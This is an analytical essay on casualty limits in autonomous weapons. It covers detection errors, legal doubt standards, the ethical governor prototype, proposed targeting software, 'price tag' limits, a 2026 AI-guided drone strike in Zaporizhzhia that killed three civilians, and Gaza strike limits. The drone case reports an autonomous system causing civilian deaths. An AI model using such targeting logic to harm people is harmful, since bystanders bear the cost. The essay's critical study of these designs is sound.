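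Such grouping can also make a wrong decision less likely. If the original six moved together in the same way, the weapon would fire 20 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent under independence. But each time it fired, the count would be zero, so nobody looking at the result would have reason to think the limit was close.

### Best estimates, upper bounds and refusals

A rule that compares the raw count with the limit treats undetected people as absent. The rule can be improved by dividing the count by the software's known recall, which is the share of people present that it detects. If the software detects 80 per cent of people and has found four, the corrected count is 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5, and the weapon should hold fire if the limit is four.

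A stricter rule would use an upper bound, the largest number of people that the count does not reasonably exclude. With eight people present, the weapon would still count four or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, and with nine, about 2 per cent. Under the common 95 per cent standard, which sets the cutoff at 5 per cent, a count of four therefore has an upper bound of eight. The upper bound would be four or fewer only if the weapon detected at most one person.

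| What the weapon compares with the limit of four | Highest count at which it fires | Chance of firing with six people present | Chance of holding fire with four people present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 4 | 34% | 0% |
| Best estimate | 3 | 10% | 41% |
| 95% upper bound | 1 | 0.2% | 97% |

Using the upper bound nearly eliminates the wrongful strikes, but the attacker has to pass up more targets. Even with only two people present, the weapon would hold fire 64 per cent of the time. Better sensors would lower that figure. A force that finds the rule too restrictive can argue openly for a higher limit. Using the raw count would also loosen the limit, but that choice would be hidden in the software.

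Both corrections assume that someone knows the recall in the conditions of the actual strike, and neither accounts for people hidden under a roof. The rule therefore also needs to state when conditions are too poor to count at all. NATO already sets similar standards for targets. Sari describes "target selection standards" that prescribe how accurately and how recently a detection system must have located a target, and the minimum size it must be able to detect. A comparable standard for bystanders might require a recent image, adequate light and a clear view of most of the circle. In a village, roofs would cover much of the circle, so the standard would rule out nearly every strike unless the weapon had another source of information about people indoors. The Norwegian manual, which Sari also cites, requires soldiers who lose sight of a person they mean to attack to identify that person again.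 A counting rule could apply similar caution to bystanders by keeping people who walk out of view in the count until the weapon detects them leaving.

### How much doubt the law allows

The law gives only partial guidance on these choices, and its explicit rules on doubt concern the target. States disagree about how much doubt it takes before an attacker must presume that a person is a civilian. According to Sari's survey, the United Kingdom applies the presumption only in cases of "substantial doubt", Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, and France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States asks for a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. If a program correctly estimates a 60 per cent chance that a man is a soldier, attacking him would satisfy the Norwegian standard but probably not the French one. An engineer who sets the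 program's threshold is therefore taking a position on a disputed legal question.

Schmitt and Schauss reject any fixed threshold, and Sari agrees with them. In their view the acceptable doubt about a target grows with the target's value. They express this as an inequality:

value of the desired effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it

The unintended harm here is harm to civilians if the attacker has misidentified the target. An attack that would disrupt enemy command during a battle might be lawful despite a significant chance of error, but the same chance could rule out an attack on a low-level fighter. A single confidence level programmed into a weapon for all its targets could not reflect this difference.

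Adil Haque, a legal philosopher whose work Schmitt and Schauss discuss, would demand more. He holds that killing an innocent person by mistake is morally worse than sparing a dangerous one by mistake, so the certainty required should rise steeply as the target's value falls. At a minimum, he requires for every attack that the evidence that someone is a lawful target clearly outweigh the evidence against, and that there be enough reliable evidence to justify forming a belief at all. Schmitt and Schauss object that he brings moral philosophy into the law. They may be right about the law as it stands, but a state can set stricter rules for its own weapons, and Haque's second condition applies well to counting people near a target. An image taken through cloud may show nobody, but that is too little evidence to justify believing the place is empty, even if there is no evidence to the contrary.

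Schmitt and Schauss propose a sum for bystanders that resembles the formula for expected casualties. It multiplies each probability by the value of the civilian or civilian object at risk, so it also counts damage to property. The sum can include people whom no sensor has detected. Suppose a family of five usually sleeps in a house beside the target, there is a 60 per cent chance that they are home tonight, and the blast would give each of them a 50 per cent chance of death or injury. The house adds 5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.5 expected casualties, even if a count of detected people would be zero.

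Not all experts accept this weighting. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an unofficial restatement of the law on cyber operations, records a split among the experts who wrote it. A minority held that less probable harm needs less military advantage to justify it, a view shared by Schmitt and Schauss and by Gillard. The majority held that harm is either expected and counts in full, or merely speculative and does not count. In a similar expert manual on air and missile warfare, "expected" means "more likely than not".

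The two methods can give very different totals. If twenty people each face a 30 per cent risk, the weighted sum is six expected casualties. Counting only those who are more likely than not to be hit gives zero, although someone will almost certainly be hit. If ten people each face a 60 per cent risk, the weighted sum is again six, but the threshold method gives ten. The weighted sum seems the better basis for a casualty limit, because a large number of moderate risks will always raise it. Schmitt and Schauss warn, however, that their formulae describe how a commander might think and are not for mechanical calculation, which is the only way software could apply them.

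### When the weapon has to count

Population tables and long observation work best when planners know the target in advance. A weapon that searches an area for any enemy artillery piece may find one beside a house that no analyst has studied. Sari argues that the proportionality rule does not apply until such a weapon has selected a particular target, because nobody can assess the harm or the advantage without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it. A commander can decide before launch that harm to as many as N people would be acceptable for a particular gun, but if the weapon is to select among several guns, that decision has to wait until it has selected one.

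Sari sees three ways for an attacker to comply. The weapon can send its sensor data to people who make the proportionality assessment, which slows the attack and requires a communications link. The weapon can make the assessment itself, but Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that present AI lacks the judgement for it. Or the attacker can program the weapon to break off whenever it detects any risk to civilians, so that no assessment is needed. Sari thinks this would severely limit the weapon's usefulness, and that avoiding harm to civilians this way would be easier than avoiding damage to civilian property.

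The last course, breaking off at the first sign of civilians, amounts to a casualty limit of zero. It works well when detection errors are independent. In the earlier example, the chance of missing all six people would be 0.2⁶, or about one in 16,000. But a person alone would still go undetected one time in five, and a family under a roof would go undetected every time. This course avoids the proportionality judgement only when the system detects at least one civilian.

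### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

A Russian attack shows how little the public may know about what an autonomous weapon checks. On 6 July 2026 drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported that an experimental AI system had controlled that drone. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of the investigation, lists the evidence. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six gave off no radio signals. Investigators found small, unencrypted Nvidia computers inside, so experts could examine the stored terrain images and the code, which they said showed what kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise.

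On this account, an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as the petrol station, and the software then chose an object there, for instance a propane tank. Whether that makes the drone an autonomous weapon system is debatable. Sari describes the Geneva negotiators' draft of June 2026 as excluding a weapon from the definition if people determine the specific target or group of targets. The answer therefore depends on whether the target was the petrol station, which the operator chose, or the tank, which the software chose.

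Meduza's account and the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* both describe code that specified objects to attack. Neither mentions code that would check for people, count bystanders or hold fire. This is weak evidence that no such check existed, because the accounts name propane tanks as an example but do not list everything the software could recognise.

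The evidence about the drone also has gaps. It comes largely from Ukrainian officials and experts, whose country is a party to the war. The reporters photographed computers in the wreckage of two drones, but the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. A Ukrainian defence ministry adviser described a recovered drone of the same type with a different onboard computer, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax in *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*. Russia may be flying several versions, whose code may differ.

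According to Tom's Hardware, the drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to its chosen target, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. A headcount around the propane tanks might have missed them because they were under cover and because the blast happened somewhere else. To protect people from such a failure, the weapon would have to count those along its approach as well as around its target.

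## From a count to a decision: proposed rules and software designs

Once a weapon has estimated how many people are near a target, its software must use that estimate to determine whether to fire. In the simplest design, the casualty limit is one more condition for an attack. *Target profiles* (2020), a paper by the British weapons policy organisation Article 36, uses "target profile" to mean the set of conditions under which a sensor-based weapon applies force. The profile of an artillery piece might include its shape and the heat of its barrel. Adding "and no more than four people within 50 metres" would extend the profile to the gun's surroundings.

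A programmer could write that condition in a minute, but choosing the number four is much harder. Published proposals differ mainly in where that number comes from.

### The ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype called the ethical governor, with funding from the US Army. It was named after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe bounds. When a robot's ordinary control software proposes an attack, the governor checks the proposal before any command reaches the weapons. It can allow the attack, change the weapon or the release point, or block the attack.

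The governor works from a list of constraints, each either a prohibition or an obligation. Each constraint includes a plain-language description, its legal or military source, and a logical formula that a computer can evaluate. For example, the formula for one prohibition is true when the robot has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark. Prohibitions from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires "two-key" permission. The rules of engagement for a particular mission go into short-term memory.

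For each proposed attack, the governor goes through these steps:

1. Check that the certainty of the target's identification exceeds a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. Evaluate every active prohibition, and block the attack if any of them is true.
3. Evaluate the obligations, and block the attack if none of them is true.
4. Search for a weapon and a release point that keep the expected harm within the level allowed for this target.
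5. Fire if the search succeeds, and block the attack if it fails.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports which constraint was responsible so that the planning software or a human commander can try something else. In the prototype, the aircraft continues its mission.

Step 3 is unusual because it allows a lawful attack only if an order for the mission, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged", also requires it. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, a companion paper by Arkin, Wagner and Duncan on the people who operate such a robot, argues that an explicit order makes it clearer who is responsible for the killing. Requiring an order is stricter than a bare casualty limit, which lets the weapon fire at any lawful target when the count is low enough. But an order to attack all enemy convoys is so broad that it adds little restraint.

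Step 4 comes closest to a casualty limit. Its program, the collateral damage estimator, starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards any point from which the attack would violate a prohibition. For each remaining point it calculates "carnage", a figure that combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops, and it keeps the point with the lowest figure. If that figure is still too high, it repeats the search with a less effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, the governor blocks the attack.

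What counts as too high depends on the target's military necessity, a score for its importance:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

The designers call these values purely hypothetical. The table still improves on a single N because, like the law, it allows more harm for a more important target. But its bottom row, level 5, has a serious flaw. It permits every category of damage, so no strike on a target of the highest importance could fail the test. Under the law, harm can be excessive however valuable the target.

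The other rows are vague, since "low" could mean one death or ten. Zając (2023), a philosopher at the Polish Academy of Sciences, criticizes Arkin's table for this, along with a simpler one by Wright, the former US Army lawyer in Iraq, which rates both harm and advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial. If the two ratings match, Wright considers the attack proportionate, though he advises against it in a counter-insurgency. Zając objects that people who used to argue about "excessive" would now argue about "moderate". He is right, but with a table they at least have to argue before the strike and treat similar cases alike.

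The search for a weapon also falls short of the duty to minimise harm, because it stops at the first weapon that passes. Suppose the table allows low damage, and a bomb would probably kill one civilian and a missile none. The search accepts the bomb without checking the missile. There may be a good reason to prefer the bomb, which in the prototype's invented data had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy, against 20 per cent for a missile. But that judgement requires comparing the two weapons, which the procedure does not do.

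### Two simulated missions

The designers demonstrated the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. An unmanned aircraft with four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs flew a fixed route over two "kill zones", the areas where it could attack soldiers, small convoys and tanks. Its control software tried to attack every enemy it identified, so the governor was the only restraint.

In one mission, the aircraft found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery. The scene came from a 2006 news report that the US military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor blocked the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. It did not estimate how many mourners might die, so the mission did not test proportionality. This prohibition would not have applied if the fighters had gathered beside a crowded wedding in an ordinary field.

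The other mission did involve a casualty estimate. An enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a stationary taxi. The governor rejected release points from which a bomb would damage the hospital or the flats, and found one that spared both, but no point could spare the taxi. Because the table allowed low collateral damage, the governor approved the strike even though it might kill the people in the taxi.

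Here the casualty limit is used as a permission. At the moment of the strike, nobody judged whether destroying this convoy justified killing the people in the taxi. The decision followed from a necessity score of 2, which the designers call relatively low when they introduce the mission and moderate when they explain the result. If the scale's own designers describe the same score inconsistently, officers using it in a war probably would too.

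The rule that protected the flats was also narrow, because it only kept the building outside the radius of structural damage, which the prototype assumed to be 500 feet. The assumed radius for civilian casualties was 2,000 feet. People in the street outside the flats therefore depended on the casualty estimate for protection, and it included them only if the software had detected them.

The simulations showed that the program followed its rules when it had correct information. The taxi was "clearly identified", and so was the convoy. The designers acknowledge that accurate discrimination is a major assumption of their research, so the demonstration did not test the counting errors that matter most near a limit. It also did not compare the predicted casualties with real blast damage, or the governor's choices with those of experienced commanders.

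### The operator's override

A casualty limit restrains a weapon only if its operators don't override it. Arkin and colleagues describe an override that works in both directions. An operator can stop an attack at once from the console, but allowing an attack that the governor has blocked is deliberately laborious. The software displays each constraint the attack would violate, with an explanation, and the operator must tick them off one by one. Two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must then send separate coded authorisations, and the system automatically notifies higher authorities.

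The designers do not generally recommend this second kind of override and suggest that it may be wiser to leave it out, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". Leaving it out seems the better choice for a casualty limit. With the override, the limit works much like the American cut-off value, and the two signatures could become a formality, as approvals to exceed that value may have.

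The published logic also has a flaw. The override reverses the governor's decision instead of setting the weapon to "fire" or "do not fire". Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator presses stop, which reverses the decision to "do not fire". A family then walks into the blast area, and the governor's decision changes to "do not fire". If the override is still on, it reverses that decision too, and the weapon can attack. A real system would need separate signals for stopping and firing, or would have to cancel the override whenever the governor's decision changed.

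The same prototype includes a "responsibility advisor", which operators use before the mission. It checks their training, shows them each obligation to use force, and prompts them to type their names to accept responsibility. In the feasibility test, one of the experimenters played an untrained user and confirmed that the right warnings appeared. The experimenters left it to later experiments to test whether the warnings would change anyone's behaviour. Arkin and colleagues also assign responsibility to the people who write the rules of engagement and to those who translate them into code. For a casualty limit, translating the rules includes turning a phrase such as "low collateral damage" into a number.

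### Readiness scores and later software

Arkin's more recent work is about how to test such weapons. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes "autonomous readiness levels" that would show a commander how far to trust a weapon in a given type of mission. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the work, and two of the four authors are from Lockheed Martin, the US arms manufacturer.

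The weapon would receive a score for each of five Pentagon principles on responsible AI. A score of 0 means that the proposed use is illegal, and 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher scores represent percentage improvements on that minimum. An optional letter marks an ethical capability beyond what the law requires, such as A for deliberately reducing civilian harm even when this somewhat hinders the mission.

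To reach a score, testers begin with the broad claim that the weapon acts ethically. They break it into smaller claims until they can check each one by observation, such as that the sensors detected a vehicle. They then rate how ethically difficult the mission is and how capable the weapon's design is, and run many variations of the mission in a simulator to see how the weapon behaves. The simulations could help test a casualty limit, because testers could move the taxi, hide people indoors or add a crowd, and record how often the weapon fired when it should not have.

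It's unclear, though, what it would mean for a weapon to score as 20 per cent more lawful than the minimum. The paper also describes proportionality as avoiding more force than the military objective requires, whereas the rule in Additional Protocol I compares civilian harm with military advantage. A test based on the paper's definition could pass a strike that uses the smallest bomb able to destroy a lorry, even if the bomb would cause excessive harm to the people around it.

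The knowledge graph linking the claims to the evidence was still being developed when the paper appeared, and the paper gives no scores for any weapon. The paper's worked example is the 2009 convoy, with the same hospital, flats and taxi.

Software that looks for civilians has advanced further than software that decides whether to risk harming them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a demonstration by Palantir, a US data company that works on the Pentagon's Maven targeting system. The program combined several sources of data to identify whether civilians were in or next to proposed target buildings. It informs human planners, and a person still decides whether to strike. The magazine presents speed as a large part of the program's appeal. Deptula, the retired general who opposed a zero limit against Islamic State, told the magazine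 that approval for a strike in Syria in 2015 could take more than 45 days.

### A commander's targeting cycle in software

Arkin's governor checks an attack that other software has proposed. In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers go further and design a system that would take over all of a commander's functions. They presented the design in 2022 at COINE, a workshop on norms and ethics in systems of interacting software agents.

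One proposed software design is modelled on the targeting cycle that NATO and US staffs follow. In that cycle, a commander clarifies the goal, analyses possible targets, considers the available weapons, matches weapons to targets, carries out the attack and assesses the result. The software first lists every decision open to it, each a combination of target, weapon and method. It predicts the possible results of each decision and their probabilities. It then scores the results for military advantage and for incidental harm to civilians, and calculates each decision's expected score on both.

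Every decision must then pass a series of filters. One removes weapons that a treaty forbids, and another removes attacks that would not serve the commander's goals. A third chooses the less harmful of two targets that offer a similar advantage. The proportionality filter is a formula:

incidental harm ÷ military advantage ≤ p

Here p is the most harm allowed for each unit of advantage. If p is 0.5, a gun worth 4 units would justify up to 2 units of harm, and a headquarters worth 40 would justify up to 20. A fixed casualty limit allows the same harm for both. The formula also sets a ceiling for even the most valuable target, unlike the open-ended bottom row of Arkin's table.

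This flexibility makes the acceptable number of casualties much harder to find. In the proposed system, people score a large set of possible results on each value at stake, and a machine-learning model learns to predict those scores for new situations. The acceptable number then depends on p, on the scores people gave and on what the model learned from them. A commander can object to an explicit limit of four casualties if it seems too high, but would find it much harder to notice that the people scoring the results had rated artillery strikes slightly too favourably.

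Dividing harm by advantage also requires scores that people cannot easily supply. The ratio makes sense only if a score of 4 represents twice the advantage of a score of 2 and zero means no advantage. Suppose one strike would cause 2 units of harm for 2 of advantage, and another 3 units of harm for 4 of advantage. The ratios are 1 and 0.75, so the second strike looks better. If the labellers had started their advantage scale ten points higher, the ratios would be about 0.17 (2 ÷ 12) and 0.21 (3 ÷ 14), and the first strike would look better, although neither strike has changed. Military planners can often rank targets, but a ranking does not determine where the scale starts.

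The filter for minimising harm uses the same ratio, so it can choose a more harmful attack if the extra advantage is large enough. Kwik and colleagues defend this by arguing that the law requires only feasible precautions and lets commanders consider the success of the operation. This reading of the law is fair when a precaution would ruin the attack, but less convincing when a smaller bomb would be nearly as effective.

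The designers consider transparency a strength of their system. Neural networks would interpret the scene, and explicit logical rules would apply the legal tests, so an investigator could see which test an attack had passed. But the most disputed judgements are the inputs to those rules. The record might show a ratio of 0.4 and a limit of 0.5 without showing why the network gave the target an advantage of 5. The designers reply, in effect, that the law sets no rigid method for assessing advantage and that human assessments are subjective too. However, an officer can answer questions about an assessment afterwards.

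Nobody has tested any of this. The position paper leaves building the modules to later work, and the designers accept that some functions, such as telling combatants from civilians, may remain very difficult. They add that armed forces may be developing similar systems in secret.

### Limits that people set in advance

Other proposals have people judge whether civilian harm would be excessive, and the weapon only applies their judgement. *Collateral Damage*, a trade-magazine article, quotes the international lawyer Noam Lubell on a possible reason for this division. He says that technology for calculating civilian harm is in active use, but that balancing the harm against military advantage is "something that we cannot imagine a machine doing".

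In *Out of the Loop*, an article on autonomous weapons and the law of war, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) suggest that a human could give the weapon "a base maximum collateral damage level of X for a tank", having already decided that X generally complies with proportionality. The weapon would estimate the harm from each strike, much as US analysts do, and compare the estimate with X. In intense fighting, they write, "valuing an enemy tank at one civilian would generally be reasonable".

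The word "generally" is a problem because the proportionality rule applies to each attack, and the authors stress that a target's value changes. A tank firing on friendly troops matters more than one far from the front, and a headquarters matters more early in a war than when its army is close to defeat. They conclude that X must be either very conservative or adjustable. If even one civilian death would be too many for a tank at some stage of the war, the commander should not send a weapon whose limit is fixed at one. An earlier article, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013), was stricter and called for a limit that was both conservative and adjustable by human operators. The earlier version is better because a low limit protects civilians from mistakes about the target's value, and adjusting the limit protects them when that value changes.

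An operator could adjust the limit before launch or by radio during the flight. The two lawyers also expect weapons to eventually adjust their own limits. They think a weapon could reasonably allow more harm if it found a concentration of tanks, since each tank is more dangerous in a group, or if a tank was driving towards the front.

Automatic increases of this kind carry a risk that automatic reductions do not, because every error that raises the limit exposes people to a strike that the commander's original limit would have prevented. An enemy might park inflatable decoys beside a real tank, and the limit would then allow more civilian deaths to destroy one vehicle. Even when the tanks are real, the total can grow large. If ten tanks shelter in a village and the limit for each rises from one to three, the weapon may be allowed to cause up to 30 expected casualties instead of ten. A safer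 design would let the software lower the limit by itself but require a person to raise it.

Schmitt and Thurnher reject the demand that a weapon foresee every situation, since the law requires only reasonable decisions from human commanders. Their argument defends a commander who sets a careful limit, but it does not settle whether a number can replace judgement on the spot. Ramos (2026) argues for such judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, drawing on his experience with a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan.

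### Zając's price tags

Zając gives the fullest argument for separating the parts of the proportionality test. He writes more about ethics than law, but he uses the legal test's three steps, which different people can perform: estimating harm, assessing advantage and judging excess. A general often relies on an analyst's estimate of the harm and still makes a valid judgement. Zając considers predicting the effects of a bomb "physics, not ethics", so he sees no reason why the general could not use reliable software instead of the analyst.

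That phrase claims a little too much, because the estimate depends not only on the physics of the blast but also on where people are and whether they are civilians. Zając addresses some indirect harm, such as deaths after a strike cuts off a city's electricity. Since power stations and waterworks rarely move, staff can list them in the weapon's memory and forbid attacks near them. A list of buildings would not include displaced families, who move often.

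He agrees that current software cannot assess the military advantage or judge whether civilian harm would be excessive. People must therefore do both beforehand, and he proposes three ways to arrange this.

The most cautious proposal is to use autonomous weapons only where no civilians are present, or to forbid any attack that could cause more than negligible harm to them. Zając thinks this would still allow attacks on most naval targets and almost all aerial ones, and in deserts, jungles and fortified zones. Such weapons could also take risks that soldiers would not, for example by waiting until the enemy fires first. But they could still attack the wrong aircraft, even with no bystanders nearby. In 1988 the crew of the US warship Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down with civilians on board. Schmitt uses the case to show that people make such errors too.

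For a strike on a particular target, a commander would judge the advantage, decide how much harm would be excessive and give the weapon that limit. On arrival, the weapon would estimate the harm and attack only if it was within the limit. Zając compares this to sending a pilot with the same instructions. He adds that a pilot who wants the strike to succeed may be tempted to lower the estimate, whereas software has no such wish. The commander's judgement would expire after a period that depended on the target. A railway line that supplies an army will probably matter just as much tomorrow, but a house at the centre of the enemy's defences may not matter in an hour.

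Any preset limit should have such an expiry date, but the date does not guard against a sudden change before the limit expires. Zając accepts this and says that a pilot out of radio contact would be acting on equally old instructions, although a pilot might notice the change.

His most controversial proposal concerns targets that the weapon finds by itself. Planners would put a "price tag" on each class of military hardware in one sector of the front. In his words, "commanders would decide every few days how many civilian lives are worth sacrificing" to destroy a generic target such as a tank. He believes this is possible because soldiers in tactical combat rarely know how one tank affects the war. They know that destroying it weakens the enemy, and this part of the advantage is about the same for most tanks.

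The legal scholar Marcus Wagner objects that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar at a given moment is worth. Zając replies that this may be true months ahead but is often false an hour ahead, because otherwise nobody could fire artillery or a torpedo, which take time to arrive. Louise Doswald-Beck, another lawyer, thinks it is impossible to say that a factory is worth a certain number of civilians. Zając agrees that no one can defend an exact figure such as 241, but argues that reasonable people can still agree that killing 100 civilians to destroy a tank is almost always excessive and that killing one usually is not.

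The reply works, but it supports only a low limit on civilian casualties. Reasonable people disagree over a wide range between one and 100, and a weapon needs a single number. If the aim is to attack only when the harm is clearly acceptable, that number has to come from the bottom of the range.

The same reasoning applies to differences within a class. Zając says that the weapons he proposes would be more cautious than soldiers, because they would ignore the extra advantage from a tank's position. That follows only if planners base the casualty limit on the least valuable tank that the weapon might attack. If they use the average value, the limit will be too high for every tank worth less than that. Wrecks make the problem worse, since a weapon may not recognise that a tank no longer works. Suppose planners would accept 2.0 expected casualties for a working tank, and one in five of the tanks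 the weapon finds is a wreck. If the limit is proportional to the average value of the targets, they should lower it to 1.6, but an attack on a wreck would still endanger civilians for no military benefit.

Daniele Amoroso, who has written a book on autonomous weapons and international law, objects that price tags trivialise proportionality by turning it into arithmetic. Zając answers that doctors already use formulae written in advance to triage emergencies and distribute vaccines, and that few people would prefer each doctor's intuition. The analogy supports consistency, which is a real benefit. But a price tag needs a stronger justification than fairness between cases, because it imposes deaths on people who gain nothing from the strike, while a vaccine formula distributes help among people who all stand to gain from it.

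### Comparing the rules

These designs contain most of the forms that a casualty rule can take. The forms differ in what someone has to supply and in how they fail:

| Rule | What people must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No strike if anyone is near | A distance from the target | Excludes most targets in inhabited areas |
| One fixed limit | One number | Treats a sentry and a headquarters alike |
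| Table by target value | A number for each class of target, with regular revisions | Treats every target in a class alike |
| Expected-casualty limit | A number, and each person's probability of harm | Can hide a small chance of many deaths |
| Cap across many strikes | A total for an area or period, and a shared tally | Does not restrain any single strike |
| Referral above the limit | A number, a working link and an officer with time to decide | Breaks down when the link does |

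The first rule is the easiest to defend because nobody has to decide how many civilian lives a tank is worth, and no person the weapon detects is deliberately put at risk. The rule would restrict the weapon little at sea or in a desert. In a town it would prevent the weapon's use almost all the time, which gives commanders a reason to shrink the distance until the rule offers very little protection.

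A fixed limit above zero is hard to justify once planners have the information for a table of limits by target type. A single limit high enough for a headquarters is too high for a lorry, and lowering it to suit the lorry would rule out most attacks on the headquarters. A table can set a suitable limit for each, but it also creates an incentive to put targets in a higher category than they belong in, so the classification needs as much scrutiny as the limits.

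### Heads and expected casualties

A number means different things in a headcount limit and an expected-casualty limit. In an illustrative example, ten people are near a target. Three of them each have a 0.6 chance of being hit, and the other seven each have a 0.1 chance:

expected casualties = (3 × 0.6) + (7 × 0.1) = 2.5

With ten people present and 2.5 expected casualties, a headcount limit of five forbids the strike but an expected-casualty limit of five allows it. Nobody's chance of being hit can exceed 1, so expected casualties can never exceed the headcount for the same group of people. Replacing a headcount limit with an expected-casualty limit of the same number therefore loosens the rule or leaves it unchanged. A commander who wanted the new rule to stop this strike would have to set the limit below 2.5.

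The word "expected" can also make harm sound less likely than it is. If the ten people's chances of being hit are independent, the probability that nobody is hit is 0.4³ × 0.9⁷, or about 3 per cent, so the strike is almost certain to hit someone even though it is well within the limit.

Even so, an expected-casualty limit can give the attacker a reason to choose a smaller warhead. Suppose the smaller warhead reduces the three high probabilities from 0.6 to 0.2 and the seven low ones to almost zero. Expected casualties fall from 2.5 to about 0.6, but the headcount within a fixed distance is still ten. A headcount limit would therefore treat both warheads the same, while an expected-casualty limit set between 0.6 and 2.5 would allow only the smaller one.

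Because expected casualties are an average, a limit on them can permit a strike with a small chance of disaster. A strike that will certainly hit two people has 2.0 expected casualties. So does a strike with a 1 per cent chance of bringing down a building on 200 people and a 99 per cent chance of harming nobody. A limit of two permits both. Planners who consider the second strike worse could add a separate limit on the largest plausible number of casualties, or keep a headcount limit alongside the limit on expected casualties.

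### Many strikes under one limit

Limits on single strikes can also permit a total that nobody has considered. Suppose a force carries out 200 strikes, each with 1.5 expected casualties, under a limit of two per strike. Every strike is within the limit, but the expected total is 300 casualties.

That total is not automatically unlawful. If each target was valuable enough, each strike may have been proportionate. If the advantage depended on the strikes working together, the law would require the attacker to weigh their combined harm. But a political leader who approved a limit of two casualties per strike might have refused a plan expected to cause 300. The software would never have presented that plan for approval, because each weapon compared only the 1.5 casualties expected from its own strike with its limit of two.

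A cap on the total would force someone to consider it. With a cap of 100 expected casualties, the force could carry out 66 strikes at 1.5 each, for a total of 99. Commanders would then have to stop or explain why they needed more. The cap would also protect people who live near several targets. If ten separate strikes each give the same person a 0.1 chance of being hit, the person's overall chance is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent, although their risk adds only 0.1 to each strike's estimate.

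A running total can also be used to check the casualty estimates. One strike that kills five people after an estimate of 1.5 may have been bad luck, but if 200 strikes with that estimate cause 600 casualties instead of the expected 300, the estimates were almost certainly too low. This check requires someone to count the casualties afterwards, which the RAND study found very difficult in air campaigns.

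A cap also has drawbacks. Weapons have to share a tally, which is hard when they can't communicate. Early strikes on minor targets can reach the cap before an important target appears. Commanders may also come to treat the cap as an allowance to use up. A limit for each strike is still needed, because otherwise a single attack could reach the cap by itself.

### When nobody answers

Referral is the only form in which a high estimate leads to a new decision by a person. Zając suggests that a weapon unable to send live video might still send its casualty estimate in a small packet of data, wait for the commander's decision and act on it. This would preserve much of the American system, in which a higher estimate required a more senior officer to decide. Planners could also set a low limit without automatically losing valuable targets whose estimates exceeded it.

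The weakness is that forces want autonomous weapons mainly for situations where communication is poor or fighting is too fast for people, as Zając concedes. A drone cut off from its operator could not refer a decision to anyone, and Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control.

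A referral rule therefore needs an instruction for when no reply arrives. If the instruction is to hold fire, an enemy can protect its most valuable equipment by placing jammers nearby. If the instruction is to attack, the casualty limit no longer restrains the weapon whenever the link fails. Commanders under pressure would be tempted to choose attack, so whoever approves the limit should also approve the instruction for when no reply arrives.

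## Casualty limits and automated estimates in Gaza since October 2023

Israel's air campaign in Gaza is the best-documented recent case of a military combining numerical casualty limits with automated estimates of how many people were near a target. Human officers approved the strikes, so the campaign is evidence about limits and estimates, not about fully autonomous weapons. But software suggested many of the targets and calculated many of the headcounts, and the officers' superiors had set the casualty limit in advance. An autonomous weapon with a programmed limit would depend on similar inputs.

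Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations. *‘Lavender’* (2024), which the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine produced with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relies on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024) draws on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, most of them also anonymous. The Times reporters verified the orders with officers who knew their content. The orders are therefore firmer evidence than the accounts of how officers applied them, which depend mostly on memory.

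### The order of 7 October

At 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, while Hamas-led fighters were still inside southern Israel, Israel's military leadership authorized mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. Kingsley and colleagues report that the order also let them pursue the lowest-ranking fighters, who had never been a priority in earlier wars in Gaza. In those wars, officers approved many strikes only after concluding that no civilians would be hurt. They could sometimes risk killing up to five civilians, and only rarely ten or more.

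The limit of 20 was the highest on a four-level scale. Level Zero allows no risk to civilians, Level One up to five civilian deaths, Level Two up to ten and Level Three up to 20. Level Three became the standard that day. If the scale already existed, as this account suggests, raising the limit only required choosing a different level, not writing a new rule. A limit set in a weapon's software would be at least as easy to change.

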